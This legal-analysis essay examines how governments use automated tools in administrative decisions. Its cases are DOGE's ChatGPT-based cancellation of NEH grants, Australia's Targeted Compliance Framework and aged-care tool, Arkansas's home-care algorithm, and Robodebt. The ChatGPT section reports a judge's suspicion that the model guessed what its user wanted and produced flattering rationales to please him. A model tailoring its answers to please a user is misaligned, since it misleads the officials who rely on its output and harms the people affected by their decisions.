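In the spring of 2025, American officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, after one of them asked ChatGPT about the projects. Judge Colleen McMahon's ruling of 7 May 2026 depended largely on who had made the decision, and it drew on an unusually full record of documents and testimony.

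The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and public programmes. Congress gave the agency's chairperson, whom the Senate must confirm, the power to make grants. Before deciding on an application, the chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of 26 private citizens with expertise in or commitment to the humanities. The agency had rarely cancelled grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in about two decades, all involving grantees who had not kept to the terms.

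In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants made under President Biden and rated each one's connection to DEI and a few related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created inside the Executive Office of the President to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grant administration or judging work in the humanities.

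Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for keywords such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted the results under headings like "Craziest Grants". Then, for each grant that NEH staff had rated not applicable, he pasted the short description from the agency's spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and followed by an explanation.

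Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and was unsure how it understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany because the project celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It also answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas, because the programme "focuses on veterans".

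McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox wanted and produced rationales to please him. That is possible, but the wording of the question alone explains much of the output. Nearly any humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture or identity, and Fox gave ChatGPT no definition that would have excluded the Dutch settlers of Albany.

ChatGPT's answers also affected the outcome less than one might expect, and for most of the grants they supplied only a reason for cancellation. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that were labelled DEI and cancelled because of it. DOGE's cancellation lists had about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. So roughly 420 grants were on the lists without the label, about ten times as many as DOGE spared. Although a "yes" ruled out keeping a grant, getting a "no" gave it little protection.

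Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in spreadsheets with a "DEI Rationale" column, and sent them to Michael McDonald, the acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. When lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that some of the rationales made no sense.

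On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted there had been no such pressure from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied the next day, asking DOGE to spare projects whose rationale showed no real connection to DEI. He added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

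DOGE staff drafted the cancellation notices, and Fox sent them between 1 and 3 April from an address outside the agency's usual system. Each ended with the typed signature "/s/ Michael McDonald". McDonald had not typed it himself, but he had let DOGE use his name. In one version, grantees read that their project no longer served the agency's priorities and had materially failed to comply with its terms, although DOGE had not checked anyone's compliance. That version mentioned neither DOGE nor ChatGPT.

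DOGE sent the notices in the name of the official whom the law had put in charge, and did not mention the outsiders who had chosen the grants or the software they had used. This reverses the usual form of decision laundering, in which officials blame a system for their own decisions.

### How the process came out

Some NEH employees told grantees privately that DOGE was responsible. One division director wrote that the cancellations were "not an agency decision". ChatGPT's role became public much later.

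Three scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and several grantees sued on 12 May. They argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), that DOGE had acted beyond its legal authority (ultra vires), and that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech.

In July 2025 McMahon suspended the cancellations because the free speech claim was likely to succeed. She found that the ultra vires claim was unlikely to succeed on the evidence she had, but she did not yet know how Fox and Cavanaugh had chosen the grants or that they had overruled McDonald. The ultra vires claim succeeded ten months later, and the main difference was the new evidence.

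In an APA case the agency has to give the court its administrative record, meaning all the material its decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. In *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the government produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. None of them showed how anyone had selected grants, what criteria they had applied or whether they had used AI. In an opinion dated 18 December, McMahon held that this was not the whole record. Courts do not accept justifications that an agency thinks up afterwards, so she could not test the agency's reasons without knowing what they had been at the time. She ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to seek material from everyone who had taken part in the decisions.

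About 3,700 more documents followed. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched for documents in good faith, and that the court had been wrongly told the first record was complete. According to ACLS, the public learned about the ChatGPT process when the associations filed for judgment on 6 March 2026, eleven months after the notices went out.

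The plaintiffs were also lucky that Fox had kept the prompt and ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet, with more than a thousand rows on one tab. If he had saved only a final list of grants, they would have had to rely on his memory of what he had asked. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had all used Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, and the associations asked the judge to penalise the government over the lost messages. She refused, because they had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case.

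An English claimant would have found this much harder, because nearly everything would have depended on the government's candour.

### Whether ChatGPT was to blame

By the time of the judgment, the government no longer disputed that it had cancelled grants for their perceived connection to DEI. According to McMahon, it argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. But in the passage she quotes from its brief, the government wrote that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out relevant context in the descriptions and to "inform" the rationales. That sounds more like a claim that ChatGPT had a minor role than an attempt to blame it. McMahon rejected both versions of the argument.

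She first considered who had set the task. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and decided that a connection to DEI was what mattered. ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and people are responsible for the instruments they use.

DOGE then adopted the results. Fox copied ChatGPT's rationales word for word into the spreadsheets he used to build the final list. He described ChatGPT's answers as an intermediary step, but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's DEI label. This is fairly strong evidence that he did not seriously check the answers, because anyone who did would have rejected some of more than a thousand answers of this quality.

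Fox also defended ChatGPT's answers under oath. ChatGPT had flagged as DEI a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873. When asked why, Fox answered, "It's focused on a singular race." It would be hard to blame the software for a classification that Fox still endorsed in a deposition.

McMahon's broadest statement, in the equal protection part of her opinion, is that the government cannot treat AI output as the act of an independent party that came between the government and the harm. She reasoned that the constitutional injury lies in the government's use of the classifications to decide which grants to cancel. Once the government adopts the output in its official actions, the classifications are its own for constitutional purposes. Fox had admitted that he did nothing to make sure the way ChatGPT applied the term DEI would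 not discriminate by race.

The same reasoning should apply to other cases where officials adopt a model's output. It does not settle cases where an official rejects many of a model's answers and keeps the rest after real thought. The decision would almost certainly be the official's, but a claimant might struggle to show that the model's bias had affected it.

McMahon identified Fox and Cavanaugh as the decision-makers and objected to them because they worked for DOGE. She did not hold that Congress's power had passed improperly to ChatGPT, so the ruling is narrower than a ban on letting AI decide.

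### The grounds of the judgment

The court ruled that DOGE had acted beyond its legal authority and that the cancellations violated the rights to free speech and equal protection. How DOGE used ChatGPT was important evidence for all three findings.

American courts allow ultra vires claims outside the ordinary statutory routes only when no statute rules out review, the claimant has no adequate alternative, and the officials plainly exceeded their powers. McMahon found that no statute gave DOGE any power over NEH grants. Trump's orders described its role as advising agency heads. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory", to keep it outside the freedom-of-information law. That made it difficult to argue that DOGE could lawfully have decided anything.

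The government therefore needed McDonald to be the decision-maker, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". The judge thought no reasonable person could accept this. McDonald had written to Fox that it was DOGE's decision, DOGE had overruled him, and he could not explain why some grants were listed to keep and others to cancel. She called his signature a "fig leaf". An English court would probably have reached the same result under the rule on advice, because DOGE had dictated the outcome to the person the statute named.

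McDonald could have avoided part of this problem by running the prompt himself and believing the answers, because the decision would then have come from the right office. It would still have faced both constitutional objections and McMahon's view that the NEH statute does not authorise anyone to revoke grants en masse on ideological grounds.

On free speech, the judge found that NEH grants support private expression, so the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes the views it sees in the work. Cancelling grants for a perceived viewpoint was a violation whether or not ChatGPT had applied the DEI label correctly. She also found that DOGE had unlawfully punished grantees for their perceived association with the Biden administration, a finding that covered the grants that never got the DEI label.

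On equal protection, Fox's list of search terms was direct evidence that he had sorted projects by race, religion, sex and sexual orientation. ChatGPT's answers added hundreds of examples in which the only reason given for a label was that the project concerned, say, Black history or Jewish women.

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and without legal effect, permanently barred the government from enforcing them and ordered it to notify every affected grantee. The ruling covers the whole class of people and organisations who lost grants in this way. It does not order the government to pay them. Claims for money under a federal contract generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

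### The claim of arbitrary action and the appeals

Judge McMahon never decided whether the cancellations were arbitrary under the APA. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear APA challenges to cancelled grants. The Authors Guild plaintiffs conceded that these orders appeared to rule out their APA claims for now, but preserved the issue for appeal. Since the plaintiffs could get the same relief on their other claims, McMahon chose to wait for a full Supreme Court decision.

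So the plaintiffs exposed the process largely through the APA, but the court did not use the APA to condemn it. The December order to complete the record applied the APA's rules on what an agency must put before the court. The plaintiffs might have obtained some of the same documents through their constitutional claims, but the order they won depended on their APA claim, which the court then did not decide. As a result, no court has decided whether asking ChatGPT a one-line question about a term nobody had defined is an arbitrary way to cancel a grant.

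The scholarly associations filed one appeal before the judgment, on 1 August 2025, against the ruling that had dismissed some of their claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Those claims concerned the wider dismantling of the NEH, including closed programmes and staff cuts. On 11 September the federal appeals court for New York refused to speed up the appeal.

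The government had 60 days to appeal the May 2026 judgment, and it is unclear whether it did. Its best argument on appeal would probably be about jurisdiction, because the Supreme Court's emergency orders could support sending disputes over cancelled grants to the Court of Federal Claims. The ultra vires ruling is also vulnerable, because the Supreme Court limited such claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) to action that defies "a specific prohibition" in a statute, and nothing in the NEH statute mentions DOGE. McMahon answers that a body with no statutory power at all is a clearer case than one that misreads the power it has. That seems sensible, but a higher court could read the limit more literally. Her treatment of ChatGPT as the government's instrument looks safer, because Fox wrote the question, copied the answers and agreed with them under oath.

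## The duty not to fetter discretion

Unlike the officials who cancelled the humanities grants, the housing director has the legal power to decide. She risks fettering that discretion, which means unlawfully binding it in advance so that the individual case can no longer affect the outcome.

### British Oxygen and Lavender

For this rule, Sales cites the leading English authority, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). A statute provided that a government department "may" make grants to businesses for new equipment. The department had a policy of refusing grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, but each one cost about £20, so the department refused to pay. The company argued that a fixed cutoff was incompatible with a discretion.

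British Oxygen lost in the House of Lords. Lord Reid accepted that the statute let the department choose whether to award a grant and gave no business a right to one. A department that handles many similar applications will naturally develop a policy, and he saw no objection even to one precise enough to be called a rule. However, the department had to stay willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. It had met that requirement because its officials had listened to British Oxygen, even though they had not changed their minds.

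In *H Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing* (1970), by contrast, the gravel company won. The agriculture minister had in effect dictated the refusal, but the court also objected that the housing minister's policy had kept him from using his own judgement. Once the agriculture minister opposed the application, nothing the company said about its site could have made any difference. The £25 cutoff was at least as strict as the gravel policy, but the cases came out differently because British Oxygen could in principle have persuaded the department to change its mind.

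The duty is quite weak because it requires a public body only to consider making exceptions. Viscount Dilhorne, who agreed that British Oxygen should lose, thought it rather pointless to make officials consider applications that their policy was bound to defeat. A claimant who proves fettering normally wins only a fresh decision, which may reach the same result.

The rule also applies only to discretion conferred by statute. In *Sandiford* (2014), the UK Supreme Court declined to apply it to powers that ministers hold independently of statute.

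### Questions to ask of a system

In 1971, a department could show that it was willing to listen by having an official read the company's letters. Software does not listen to anyone unless somebody designs a way for it to do so. Four questions help to show whether a system leaves room for the discretion that a statute gives:

1. **Does the statute give a choice?** "May" usually does and "must" usually doesn't. If there is no choice, there is nothing to fetter and the other questions don't arise.
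2. **Can the system produce every lawful outcome?** The housing director may lawfully pay a tenant who scores 80. If the tool rejects everyone above 55 and closes the file, one of the lawful outcomes is missing. ICE's tool had the same defect once the agency had removed "release" from its recommendations.
3. **Can an unforeseen fact enter?** Suppose a tenant fell behind because her employer's payroll failed for two months. The tool has fields for income and past arrears but not for this. A comment box on the form helps only if its contents reach someone, or something, that can affect the result.
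4. **Can anyone change the result?** That person needs the authority to change it, and also needs to know that they have it.

The last question matters most, because a person who really can change results makes up for a crude tool. Under Lord Reid's test, the city could probably let the tool issue routine refusals if tenants knew they could object and an officer read every objection with an open mind. This arrangement would still fail if the statute required the decision-maker to consider hardship even when nobody raised it.

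### A one-word change in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework went wrong because Parliament replaced a duty with a discretion and officials carried on as before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (August 2025) gives the fullest account.

People on unemployment payments have to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who fail to meet them without a valid reason get demerits. After five demerits, Services Australia, which runs the payments, interviews the person. If it finds them capable of meeting the requirements, they enter the "Penalty Zone". There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether, has to reapply and gets nothing for four weeks.

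Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 provided that the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty if the person had persistently failed and had no reasonable excuse. An officer at Services Australia decided whether the excuse was reasonable. If the officer rejected it and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once. This design fitted the statute because nothing was left to decide once the officer had rejected the excuse.

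On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". The officer now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response to this person's failure. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. If he forgot, he may have no reasonable excuse, but four weeks without income is a heavy penalty for being a few hours late.

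Nobody changed the software, and it kept cancelling payments until 4 July 2024. Officers had no way to record that a person had no excuse but should keep the payment, or to record facts that bore only on whether the penalty was fair. The officers did not consider whether it was fair either.

### The Ombudsman's reasoning

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reasoned from the text of the Act, which gave officers a broad discretion and did not limit what they could take into account. For a cancellation to be lawful, an officer therefore still had to decide whether to cancel after an excuse was rejected. The software cancelled automatically at that point, and no officer made the decision. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations did not comply with the Act and that both agencies had acted contrary to law.

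The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, told him that it had not planned any changes because the amendment was meant "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". The explanatory memorandum did say something similar, so DEWR did not invent this explanation afterwards. But it is a weak reading of the law. Courts sometimes treat "may" as imposing a duty, but it would be odd to do so where Parliament had just deleted "must".

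An ombudsman's opinion isn't binding like a judgment, and no court has ruled on these cancellations. Guidance from the Ombudsman's office accepts that Australian courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. He did not need to answer that question here, because neither a person nor a program had exercised the discretion in these cases.

### How the agencies missed it

DEWR's policy team assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

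Services Australia nearly caught the mistake. In April 2021, while the bill was in draft, it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". They met within days. DEWR repeated that the bill would support existing processes, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pressed the point again.

Quality checks didn't help either. DEWR's tests confirmed that the software followed its business rules, but they could not show that those rules were out of date. Services Australia looked for decisions that the legislation did not support, but its staff believed these decisions were supported.

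Outside lawyers noticed the error by chance in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. It made no public announcement at the time, but mentioned the problem in a note to its published statistics on 28 November, the day after staff had briefed the Ombudsman's office. A change in the statute had made the cancellations unlawful, but none of the legal duties DEWR owed to job seekers led to the error's discovery.

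This is best described as a dropped discretion, because Parliament gave officials a choice that the system never offered them. It wasn't decision laundering, since nobody in 2022 was using the software to hide a decision. It also wasn't fettering of the *Lavender* kind, in which a minister adopts a rigid policy, although the legal defect is much the same for the person losing the payment. The label fits the last few months less well, because by then somebody was making a choice that the people losing their payments did not know about. From March 2024 DEWR had draft advice that the cancellations were probably unlawful, and it let them continue. The Ombudsman thought DEWR had chosen to pass the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it.

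### How many people, and what they received

Published counts of the people affected vary widely, mainly because they refer to different errors:

- The missing discretion affected 964 people, through 985 cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the follow-up report published in December.
- Another 45 people lost payments automatically after the July pause, under section 42AM. That section deals with people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks.
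- Two earlier programming errors kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long.
- A press analysis put illegal cancellations at more than 300,000 people. The December report cites it in a footnote about section 42AM and does not adopt the figure.

Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46% of the 964, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service over most of the same period. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

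DEWR decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an officer had used the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had been paid. The recommended compensation totalled A$936,125, an average of about A$1,440 each, or roughly four weeks' payment. If DEWR applied its test correctly, using the discretion properly would have changed the result for about two-thirds of the people affected, so Viscount Dilhorne's worry about pointless reconsideration doesn't apply here.

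The Commonwealth Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People had to produce evidence about events up to three years old, after a mistake they had not made, and claim separately for further losses such as the cost of borrowing. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when it had cancelled their payment. He also found that Services Australia did not explain its penalty decisions well enough in writing, which made it harder for anyone outside the agencies to notice that a step was missing.

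His August recommendations included not resuming the cancellations until they were lawful, training staff to exercise a discretion, and continually testing the system against the law. He also told DEWR's Secretary to make the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards that the same 2022 Act required but that still did not exist. Both agencies accepted the recommendations addressed to them.

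In December 2025 the government promised to put human decision-makers into the process and to remove automation "where required by law", according to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Point (2026) reported funding of A$44 million, which also covers system repairs and some compensation. The section 42AF(2) cancellations are still on hold. Simon Duggan, DEWR's Secretary, expects them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, according to Duggan's August 2026 *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Cancellations under section 42AM resumed on 26 October 2026. The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft that autumn, while DEWR considered responses to a public consultation.

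### A statute that leaves no choice

The Australian Parliament has removed discretion over how much government-funded aged care older people get at home. Since 1 November 2025, software called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined the amount. An assessor interviews the person for up to three hours and enters the answers, then an algorithm assigns a funding classification.

Officials told a Senate inquiry that the legislation does not allow assessors to override this classification (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*). Assessors can type notes about the person, which help with the support plan, but the algorithm does not use them. When a senator asked what the human decision-maker was for, an official replied that the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately.

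On the third and fourth questions, this tool does about as badly as the Targeted Compliance Framework did. But on the officials' account of the legislation, the answer to the first question is no, because there is no discretion over the classification to fetter. An older person could still complain that the assessor entered the wrong facts, but Parliament would have to change the law before a human judgement could replace the algorithm's result.

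That argument continued through much of 2026. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that there were 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. Reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Most of the other finished requests were withdrawn or invalid. These figures don't give an overall error rate, because people who ask for a review have more reason than most to think the result is wrong.

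The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool when they believe it has underestimated someone's needs, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The governing Labor party opposed the bill and later moved to end debate on it. The government instead added an escalation route for complex cases, in which assessors can change what they enter but the algorithm still sets the funding.

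On 26 October the Ombudsman reported that the health department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). He did not test whether the results were clinically correct. He recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision where the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. In late November a Senate committee also called for a human override (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026).

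It is not yet clear whether Australia's disability insurance scheme will go the same way. In December 2025 Guardian Australia reported, from an internal briefing, that a computer program would generate people's support plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. The agency that runs the scheme, the NDIA, has since said in *A new way of planning* that trained staff will always approve plans, but staff who approve a plan may still be unable to change it. The government was still consulting between August and October 2026 on how to set the budgets.

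### The case for consistency

The health department has a serious argument for removing the override. An official told the inquiry that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level, but in some places they approved up to 60% at that level. Differences between local populations could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

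Sales argues that consistent rules protect people from officials' whims, including unconscious ones. No official in a large benefits or immigration system can check each decision against every earlier one, but software can. Supporters of overrides also tend not to mention that confident people with articulate relatives are more likely to ask for an exception. A power to depart from the rule can therefore favour those who need it least.

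But a tool treats people consistently only on the facts it counts. If it ignores the payroll failure, it treats a tenant who had two bad months the same as one who has been in arrears for years, which seems unfair. As a compromise, the doctrine lets a public body apply its rule to nearly everyone, as long as it will listen to people whose circumstances it did not foresee. If a government wants more uniformity, it can ask the legislature to remove the discretion, as Australia did for aged care, and defend the result in public. It shouldn't get the same result by buying software that leaves the discretion out.

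### Where the discretion sits

Germany's section 35a applies a similar idea before any decision is made, by ruling out full automation where there is discretion or a margin of judgement. Covilla (2024) illustrates the difference between the two in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* with the example of a health authority that inspects fruit sellers. If it finds rotten fruit, it must choose between closing the shop, imposing a fine and publicising the problem. The authority uses judgement to decide whether the fruit is rotten, and so whether the legal condition is met, and discretion to choose the penalty.

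The German rule, section 35a, would have prohibited fully automating decisions under the Australian amendment, because "may" gave discretion over the penalty. But it might not have stopped the cancellations, because it covers only decisions that a machine makes entirely, and in Australia an officer had already judged the excuse. A prohibition on full automation is easy to avoid, even by accident, if a person handles one step and software handles the next alone.

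German scholars have also criticised the section as too strict. One complaint is that it excludes software from discretionary cases even where it could help to analyse complicated facts. This seems overstated, since an authority can use software to investigate as long as a person decides. Other countries are more permissive. Covilla reads Spain's law on automated decisions as allowing discretionary ones, because it does not mention discretion. Estonia considered letting expert systems make such decisions from internal guidelines listing the available alternatives. Such a list would do well on the second question but badly on the third, because its author must anticipate everything.

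Covilla argues that AI can exercise some discretion, mainly in finding correlations and making predictions, such as when deciding which fruit sellers to inspect. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, holds that an algorithm is not itself a site of discretion. On this view, automation is dangerous because it changes the relationships between the people around the algorithm and can fetter the discretion that the legislature and the public expect them to exercise. The institution that uses the algorithm is therefore responsible for preserving that discretion.

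The disagreement matters more for benefits than for inspections, because someone about to lose four weeks' income may well have something new to say, while a fruit seller has no particular claim to make about when an inspector should call. McCann's account also fits the Australian case well. The program had no discretion to use badly, because it cancelled a payment whenever an officer recorded a failure. The discretion belonged to the officers, and it disappeared because their colleagues in policy, law and IT never worked out where on the screen officers should exercise it.

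If McCann is right, adding more inputs and outputs to a tool will not be enough unless someone remains responsible for departing from its result. DEWR's plan for human decision-makers takes roughly this approach, but officers may still cancel nearly every payment if the new discretion is just another box on the same screen, with cancellation as the default and a written justification required for anything else. ICE's officers similarly went on detaining nearly everyone.

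## Rules written into code without publication or legal basis

A power to make exceptions helps a tenant with unusual circumstances, but it does little for one who objects to the threshold itself and asks what authority the housing director had to set it at 55.

When the director lowered the threshold in March, she decided the outcome for every later applicant who scored between 55 and 69, without refusing anyone individually. Lawyers would call that a rule. The US Administrative Procedure Act, for instance, defines a rule roughly as an agency's statement of law or policy that applies to future cases. If the director had written "refuse anyone who scores 55 or more" in the staff manual, few people would doubt that she had made a rule. The software setting has the same effect more reliably, because staff can overlook a manual.

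If a number in a settings file were not a "statement" because nobody addressed it to anyone, as the city might argue, an agency could escape its duties by never writing its rules in English. A better objection is that software has thousands of settings and no court would want a public consultation on each. A sensible test is whether changing the setting changes what people get or have to do. US federal law draws a similar line, because agencies need not consult on internal procedure or on policy statements that leave officials free to decide otherwise. ICE's officers formally had that freedom but had little of it in practice.

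Someone challenging a rule can argue that the agency never properly made or published it, or that no statute allows a rule with that content. An agency can usually correct a failure to give notice by itself, but it needs the legislature to grant a power it lacks.

### Home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, the ARChoices programme pays attendants to help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing at home. It is part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. For about 17 years, according to a case digest by Midpage (2017), nurses used their own judgement to set each person's weekly hours, commonly up to 56. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced that judgement with Resource Utilization Groups, a method in which an algorithm put each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours. Nurses could no longer raise the number if they thought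 it was too low.

A group of people with severe physical disabilities sued, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. With fewer visits, people went without food, stayed in soiled clothing and missed treatments. Some were more likely to fall.

The plaintiffs argued that the department had violated Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency to give public notice of a rule before adopting it. In late 2015 the department had published a notice about renewing and combining its care programmes, but the plaintiffs said it did not disclose the new way of allocating hours, so someone who read it would have had no reason to object. The department replied that it had substantially complied with the Act, and that the people affected knew about the change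 anyway.

On 9 November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the method on the plaintiffs. It agreed that they would probably win on their claim about notice and that money could not make up for the harm in the meantime, and held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. The final ruling came on 14 May 2018, when Judge Wendell Griffen of Pulaski County found the notice inadequate and barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. By then the department had used it for about two years in a programme serving some 8,800 people, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports.

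The plaintiffs found out about the new method when their attendants began coming less often. The method was unlawful because of an omission from a notice that few of them are likely to have read. Ruling on that ground spared the court from deciding how many hours of help anyone needs, but it also meant that no judge decided whether the tiers were any good.

### A secret policy without a computer

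In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the UK Supreme Court dealt with a hidden rule that officials applied by hand. The law lets the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals while arranging to deport them. From at least 1991, according to the court's press summary on The National Archives (2011), the Home Office had a published policy that presumed in favour of release. In 2006 the press revealed that the Home Office had released more than 1,000 foreign prisoners without considering them for deportation, and the Home Secretary, Charles Clarke, lost his job. From April 2006 until September 2008, the Home Office followed an unpublished policy of refusing release to nearly all such prisoners.

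The published policy stayed in place throughout. Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment, found clear evidence that managers had directed caseworkers "to conceal the true reason for detention", according to the New Law Journal. The New York detentions in *Velesaca* were similar, but the plaintiffs in that case had to infer the policy from statistics.

The court held that the Home Secretary could not lawfully keep an unpublished policy that contradicted the published one. Six of the nine justices also held that the detentions were false imprisonment, because they did not rest on a lawful decision. According to Law Gazette's *Damages*, the court reasoned that officials have no general duty to publish every policy, but they must follow their published policy unless they have good reason not to. They must also publish whatever a person needs to know to make "informed and meaningful representations"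 before the decision.

That duty would probably help a tenant of the rent fund. If missed payments raise her score, she needs to know this to see why she should explain that her employer's payroll failed. She also needs to know that there is a cutoff. She could probably make her case without the source code, so *Lumba* is weaker support for publishing that. The reasoning doesn't depend on the form of the rule, so the same question arises for the system instructions that agencies write for language models.

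English law has no general equivalent of the American duty to consult the public before making a rule. Arkansas residents had a right to object before the state adopted the rule, whether or not it would apply to them. *Lumba* protects a person whose case is being decided, who needs to know the rule to argue her case. It is less help to a charity that objects to the rule itself because it thinks 55 is too low.

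The claimants won their challenge to the secret policy, but the court awarded them only one pound in nominal damages because they would inevitably have stayed in detention under the published policy too, as Mental Health Law Online's *Lumba (WL) v SSHD [2011] UKSC 12* notes.

### How income averaging creates a debt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used a system popularly known as Robodebt to pursue supposed overpayments of benefits. Its central rule contradicted the statute, so publishing the rule would not have made it lawful.

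Under the Social Security Act 1991, the amount of a benefit depends on what the person earns each fortnight, so someone who works irregularly can qualify for a full payment in one fortnight and nothing in the next. But the tax office's figures from employers covered longer periods, often a whole financial year. The software spread each figure evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the averaged income was higher, the software treated the person as overpaid unless they could show otherwise.

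Suppose a cook earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, when she is not on benefits. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. For simplicity, assume a full benefit of $500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn $100 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and then loses 50 cents of it for each further dollar earned.

| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
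|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $500 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $450 |

Her annual earnings are 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, or an average of $1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. On that income she would lose ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 of her benefit a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights the software therefore calculates a debt of $5,850, and the 10% penalty brings it to $6,435, although she owes nothing. The average is also $1,000 too low for July to December, but that error does not help her because she was not claiming then.

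If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the $26,000 over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year. Even exact dates would not always help a casual worker, whose shifts might vary from week to week. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation that averaging was especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

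The cook could have corrected the record, but the process made this hard. The government asked people for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some never got the letter because they had moved. Others logged on and correctly confirmed the annual figure, but nobody warned them that the software would average it. According to government figures for 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging. These details come from the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

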